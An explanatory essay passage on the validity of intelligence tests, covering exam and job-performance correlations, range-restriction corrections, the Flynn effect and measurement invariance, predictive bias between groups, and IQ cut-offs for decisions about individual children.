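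A factor leaves out most of the luck in single tests and exams, so the correlation between the actual totals would be lower. If both totals had a reliability of .90, for example, the correlation would fall from .81 to .81 × √(.90 × .90) = .73. Either correlation is very high for social science. Of the children who were average on the test factor at 11, 58 per cent got at least five good passes, the usual standard at the time. Of those one standard deviation above average, 91 per cent did, and of those one standard deviation below, 16 per cent did.

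The differences between school subjects fit Akbay's objection that exams resemble intelligence tests quite well. The general factor accounted for 58.6 per cent of the differences in marks in mathematics and 48 per cent in English, the subjects most like the test, but only 18.1 per cent in art and design. A defender can answer that mathematics takes more reasoning than art, and that examiners agree less about drawings than about sums, which lowers any correlation.

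Resemblance between the questions still can't explain the result for art, because the test includes no drawing. The 18.1 per cent share for art means a correlation of about .43. But parents who help with homework, or a child's willingness to work hard for an examiner, might raise both the test scores and the art marks.

Girls did no better than boys on the general factor at 11, but they got better exam marks in every subject except physics, and their verbal ability did not explain the difference. School marks therefore depend on something that the test does not measure, perhaps diligence.

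A head teacher who wants to know which 11-year-olds will struggle at 16 can ignore the resemblance between the test and the later exams. But the resemblance seriously weakens the .81 correlation as evidence that the test measures intelligence, because six years of schooling had already shaped the children's scores at 11. A child who has learned to solve written problems against the clock will do well both times, whatever intelligence is. An outcome less like a test would be a better check of whether the test measures intelligence.

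### Job performance and the missing applicants

Success at work is one such outcome, which researchers usually measure by asking supervisors to rate their staff. In 1998 the American psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on how employers choose people, and put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at .51. Their article had more than 6,500 citations by 2023. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reworked the earlier results in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and got a correlation of .31.

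If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves and the correlation between them is .51, about 67 per cent of applicants in the top half on the test will also be in the top half on the job. At .31 the figure is 60 per cent, and with a useless test it would be 50.

The two estimates differ mainly because of a statistical correction. A researcher can observe the performance only of people who got the job. If the employer hired on the test, these people all have fairly high scores, and the correlation among them is lower than it would have been among all the applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction and correct for it with the formula

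R = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired, R is the estimate for all applicants, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired.

If a firm hires the top half on the test, the standard deviation of scores falls from 1 to .60, so U is 1.67. But in many studies, researchers tested workers whom the firm had already hired in some other way, typically after an interview. Sackett and colleagues call these concurrent studies. The workers' scores then vary less than the applicants' only to the extent that the test correlates with the method the firm used to hire them. Sackett and colleagues found that other selection methods correlate with ability tests at .50 or less, and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, at only .30. If a firm hires the top half on a method that correlates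 at .50 with the test, U is 1.09.

The effect is easiest to see with an invented study. Suppose the test correlates at .25 with supervisors' ratings. Ratings are unreliable, and if their reliability is .60, correcting for this raises the figure to .25 / √.60 = .32. The correction for range restriction then gives:

| How the firm chose its workers | U | Estimate for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Top half on the test itself | 1.67 | .49 |
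| Top half on a method that correlates at .50 with the test | 1.09 | .35 |
| No narrowing of test scores | 1.00 | .32 |

Researchers need rejected applicants' scores to calculate U, and concurrent studies don't have them. Earlier reviewers calculated U from studies that had these scores, where firms had sometimes hired on the test, and applied it to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had done this too and had taught it to their students.

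Richardson and Norgate had questioned such corrections years before. This time the criticism came from leading specialists in selection, and others in the field resisted it. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the advice not to correct concurrent studies. Firms rarely hire on a single criterion. If a firm's combined criteria correlated at .80 with the test and it hired one applicant in ten, U would be 1.46 and the estimate in the invented study would be .45. Other critics objected that Sackett and colleagues had not allowed for job complexity, although earlier research had found that tests predict better in complex jobs.

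If hiring narrows the range of scores at all, an uncorrected estimate is too low, so the true figure is probably somewhat above .31. But a figure of .51 requires a degree of narrowing that few concurrent studies can have had. More theory about intelligence would not settle the matter, because researchers are missing the records of rejected applicants.

*Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychology, reports that structured interviews seem to have overtaken ability tests as predictors of job performance since the revision, with a correlation of .42 against .31. This doesn't make interviews a better measure of intelligence than IQ tests, and by the same reasoning the .31 cannot show that IQ tests measure intelligence well. It shows that whatever the tests measure matters at work. Because people aren't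 asked to complete patterns at work, this is better evidence than the much higher correlation with exams against Lippmann's suspicion that the tests measure only skill at puzzles.

### Scores that rise from one generation to the next

During much of the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade in many countries. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. Testers reset the average IQ with each new edition, which hides the rise, but it appears when the same people take an old edition and a new one and score higher on the old one.

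Taken literally, a rise of 18 points in sixty years means that the average person at the start would have an IQ of 82 by the standards at the end. About 21 per cent of that generation, instead of the usual 2 per cent, would be below 70, the score that American clinicians use as part of the diagnosis of intellectual disability. Few people believe that their grandparents' generation was that much less intelligent.

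A test can predict exam results within one school year even if its properties change over time, because every child takes it at about the same time. But to say whether people have become more intelligent, a psychologist has to know whether the test measured the same thing in the same way on both occasions. Beaujean (2014) points out that researchers who compare average scores assume this, although the properties of questions can change when people's abilities don't. On that view, a difference between averages is only prima facie evidence of a difference in ability.

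### When two groups' scores are comparable

The condition that the scores have to meet is called measurement invariance:

E(x | θ, group) = E(x | θ)

Here x is the score on a question or a test, θ is the person's level of the attribute, and the left-hand side is the average score of people at that level in a particular group. Once you know somebody's level, knowing their group should not change the score you expect. A stricter version requires the whole spread of scores at each level to be the same in both groups. For a single question marked right or wrong, the expected score is the chance of a right answer, so the curve showing that chance at each level must be the same in both groups.

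Suppose four pattern puzzles follow Rasch's model, with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and everyone in two generations is at level 0. Between the two generations, children's magazines start printing puzzles of the fourth kind. Children get used to the format, and the fourth puzzle's difficulty drops from 2 to 0, though nobody reasons any better. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the difficulties had stayed the same and everyone's level had risen by half a unit.

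| Puzzle | First generation | Second generation | If the level had risen by .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .73 | .73 | .82 |
| 2 | .50 | .50 | .62 |
| 3 | .27 | .27 | .38 |
| 4 | .12 | .50 | .18 |
| Expected score | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A researcher with only the total scores would conclude that the average level had risen by half a unit, because such a rise would produce the same gain. The answers to each puzzle show that this is wrong, since a real rise would have improved results on all four, and results on three did not change. Researchers test invariance in the same way, by fitting a model in which the questions keep their properties and only the people change, and rejecting it if it does not fit the answers.

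The researcher still can't tell from the answers what changed. The chances of success would also be .73, .50, .27 and .50 if the second generation had risen to level 2 and the first three puzzles had each become two units harder, perhaps because their printed instructions had gone out of date. The simpler explanation, that one puzzle changed rather than three, is usually right, but the researcher needs to know about the magazines or the instructions to be confident. If all four puzzles had become easier by the same amount, the answers would look exactly like a rise in level, and a test of invariance would not detect the change.

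Researchers can do the same with a battery of tests by adding a constant to Spearman's equation:

x = m + a × g + s

Invariance requires each subtest to keep its loading, a, and its constant, m, from one generation to the next. If only g has risen, every subtest should gain in proportion to its loading. Flynn estimated a gain of one standard deviation on abstract puzzles. If these puzzles have a loading of .6 and vocabulary has one of .8, as in the earlier example, then g must have risen by 1 / .6 = 1.67 standard deviations. Vocabulary should therefore have gained .8 × 1.67 = 1.33 standard deviations, but by Flynn's account it hardly changed.

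### What the comparisons found

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested for measurement invariance between generations in five data sets. Three were Dutch: adults' scores on Wechsler's battery between 1967 and 1999, results on an aptitude battery from 1984 and 1995, and results on a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two were Estonian and Danish scores that other researchers had already published. Invariance did not hold, and some subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people from one generation outscored people from another with the same factor levels, and did so by the same amount at every level. The gains were therefore not simply gains in the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

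The same method has undermined a reported decline in French intelligence. In 2015 Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn compared a recent French sample with the one used to standardise Wechsler's adult test in 1999. The recent sample scored lower, and they argued that intelligence in France was falling for biological reasons. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed these data and added new ones. Scores had fallen on only five subtests, all of them tests of cultural knowledge, and about a quarter of the questions in those subtests had become harder for people of equal ability. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had fallen, with a correlation of .95.

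*Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* compares the questions shared by the French editions of 1989, 1999 and 2009. More than half had changed in difficulty. Verbal questions had mostly become harder, while block puzzles and matrices had become easier. A psychologist who compared total scores would have counted the net effect of these changes as a change in intelligence.

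Norway has unusually good data because its army has given young men the same test of matrices, word similarities and mathematical problems every year since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that scores rose until 1993 mainly because conscripts got better at the matrices, then fell mainly because they got worse at the words and mathematics. Neither change came from the general factor. According to a post by RiotIQ with the same title, on a test company's forum, the researchers suspect that the words have become dated and that Norwegian schools now teach less calculation by hand. This is plausible, but it is based on what people know about Norwegian schools and vocabulary, and the statistical analysis cannot confirm it.

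Comparing brothers can also help identify the causes. An earlier Norwegian study found that scores rose and fell between older and younger brothers just as they did in the country as a whole. TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* attributes the trend to the environment, because a trend caused by some families having more children than others would not appear within families. The brothers' scores do not show which part of the environment changed, or whether it changed the men's intelligence or only their answers.

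The correlations between tests may be changing too. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports that they have weakened, possibly because people's abilities are becoming more specialised. Data on executive functioning from several countries suggest a slight strengthening instead. If the weakening is real, a population's average IQ becomes less informative, because a gain in one ability is less likely to come with gains in the others. Over the past century, trends in narrow abilities have ranged from a loss of about 0.1 IQ points a year to a gain of 0.3.

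### A theory that predicts which questions change

Unlike tests of invariance, a process theory lets researchers predict which questions should change. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, started from the way people draw analogies. In an easy matrix puzzle, the same shapes recur in each row, so you can match a square with a square. In a harder one, a circle in the first row may play the same role as a star in the second, so you have to match the shapes by role rather than appearance. Fox and Mitchum proposed that people born more recently are more used to doing this.

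If that is right, the gap between generations should be widest on the puzzles that require the most abstract matching. Fox and Mitchum worked out which puzzles in Raven's test these are, and in old data, people born around 1940 did have more trouble with them than people born around 1990. Invariance also failed in the way they expected. Among people with the same total score, the earlier generation had found more of the rules. They later found similar differences in letter and word series between two groups tested at the same age but born twenty years apart.

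These results do not prove the theory, and the researchers could not observe how anyone in the older generation thought. But the theory could have been wrong about which puzzles changed, whereas an explanation based on the changes themselves will always fit them. Psychologists who accept the theory can still disagree about whether people have become more intelligent. Learning to see shapes as roles might be an improvement in reasoning or a habit that helps mostly with this kind of puzzle. To decide, they would need a definition of intelligence and evidence about what else the habit helps with.

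### Unbiased predictions from biased measurements

Testers also want to know whether scores mean the same for men and women, or for people from different ethnic groups. Prediction and measurement can give opposite answers to this question. The American psychologist Lubinski (2025) writes that valid indicators of future learning and work performance are "predictively unbiased", although they reveal differences between demographic groups. Predictions are unbiased if people with the same *score* do equally well later, whatever their group. Invariance requires that people with the same *level* of the attribute get the same score. These conditions usually conflict if the groups differ in the attribute, as the American psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in the 1990s.

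Suppose that the average level is 0 in one group and −1 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The test has a reliability of .80 within each group and treats both alike, and later success depends on the level and on luck. Some of the people who score 0 were lucky, and in the lower group more of them were, because a score of 0 is unusually high there. The best estimate of a person's level is the group's average level plus .80 times the distance between the person's score and the group's average score. For a score of 0, this gives 0 in the first group and

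−1 + .80 × 1 = −.20

in the second. People with the same score then do worse later if they belong to the second group, so the predictions are biased in its favour, even though the test measures both groups equally well.

Now suppose that everyone in the second group loses a quarter of a point on the test for some irrelevant reason, such as unfamiliar wording. Their average score is −1.25, and the estimate for a score of 0 becomes

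−1 + .80 × 1.25 = 0.

The predictions are now unbiased because the test is biased against the second group. An employer who checks only whether people with equal scores perform equally well would find nothing wrong.

Real cases are more complicated, since supervisors' ratings may themselves be unfair and success depends on more than one attribute. The example therefore does not prove that any actual test is biased. But even the best evidence of unbiased prediction cannot establish that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Anyone who wants to explain a difference between the groups' scores has to show this separately.

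### Deciding about one child

In the Netherlands, an IQ score can determine whether someone gets a place in special education or access to care. Dutch professionals call this *slagboomdiagnostiek*, after the barrier gate used to stop cars or let them through. In *Intelligence tests and the individual* (2024), Van Hoogdalem and Bosman call the tests' problems of validity and reliability unsolvable and argue that the tests should not be used for decisions about individuals.

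Measurement error alone makes a sharp cut-off doubtful. Suppose the cut-off is 70 and the test has a reliability of .95, which is excellent. If a child scores 68, the best estimate of the true score is 100 − .95 × 32 = 69.6, with a standard deviation of 15 × √(.95 × .05) = 3.3 points. The chance that the true score is 70 or more is about 45 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for a child who scores 60.

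The choice of test adds to the uncertainty. If two batteries correlate at .85, children who score 68 on one will average 73 on the other, and almost two thirds of them will reach 70. Scores can differ even within a battery. Grieder, Bünger and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, compared different overall scores calculated from the same subtests and found that they agreed well for groups but less well for individuals. Scores also depend on the test's age. If average scores rise three points per decade, a child who gets 68 on a newly standardised test would get about 74 on one standardised twenty years earlier. In the United States, the number of children diagnosed with intellectual disability falls steadily as an edition gets older.

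The dispute also concerns a more basic problem, which statisticians call ergodicity. Nearly everything researchers know about IQ comes from differences between people, and these findings may not hold for changes within one person. Fast typists, for example, make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up will make more. Similarly, a positive correlation between reasoning and vocabulary across thousands of children does not imply that a child who learns more words will reason better. This is a good objection to explaining a child's difficulties by a general factor. It matters less if a school only wants to know how many children with similar scores later needed help, because that question is about a group.

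Hemker, Timmerman and colleagues (2025) replied in *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* that the case for abandoning the tests is too absolute. They accept some of the worries about measurement error and the circumstances in which a child takes the test. But without tests, someone still has to decide who gets help, and Hemker and colleagues argue that purely unstandardised judgments are more subjective and error-prone. Binet made his scale to avoid the same problems.

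The errors of a test do not, by themselves, show that a school would decide better without it. Critics would need to compare decisions made with and without the test, and see which children each method missed. Tests are better than unaided judgment, which is a reason to use the scores but not to let one score decide. Hemker and colleagues recommend combining scores with other valid information by rules fixed in advance. A rule might give help to any child who scores below 60, and require a second test battery and an assessment of everyday skills for any child who scores between 60 and 80. This would cost more than a single cut-off, but far fewer children would lose a school place because of two points.
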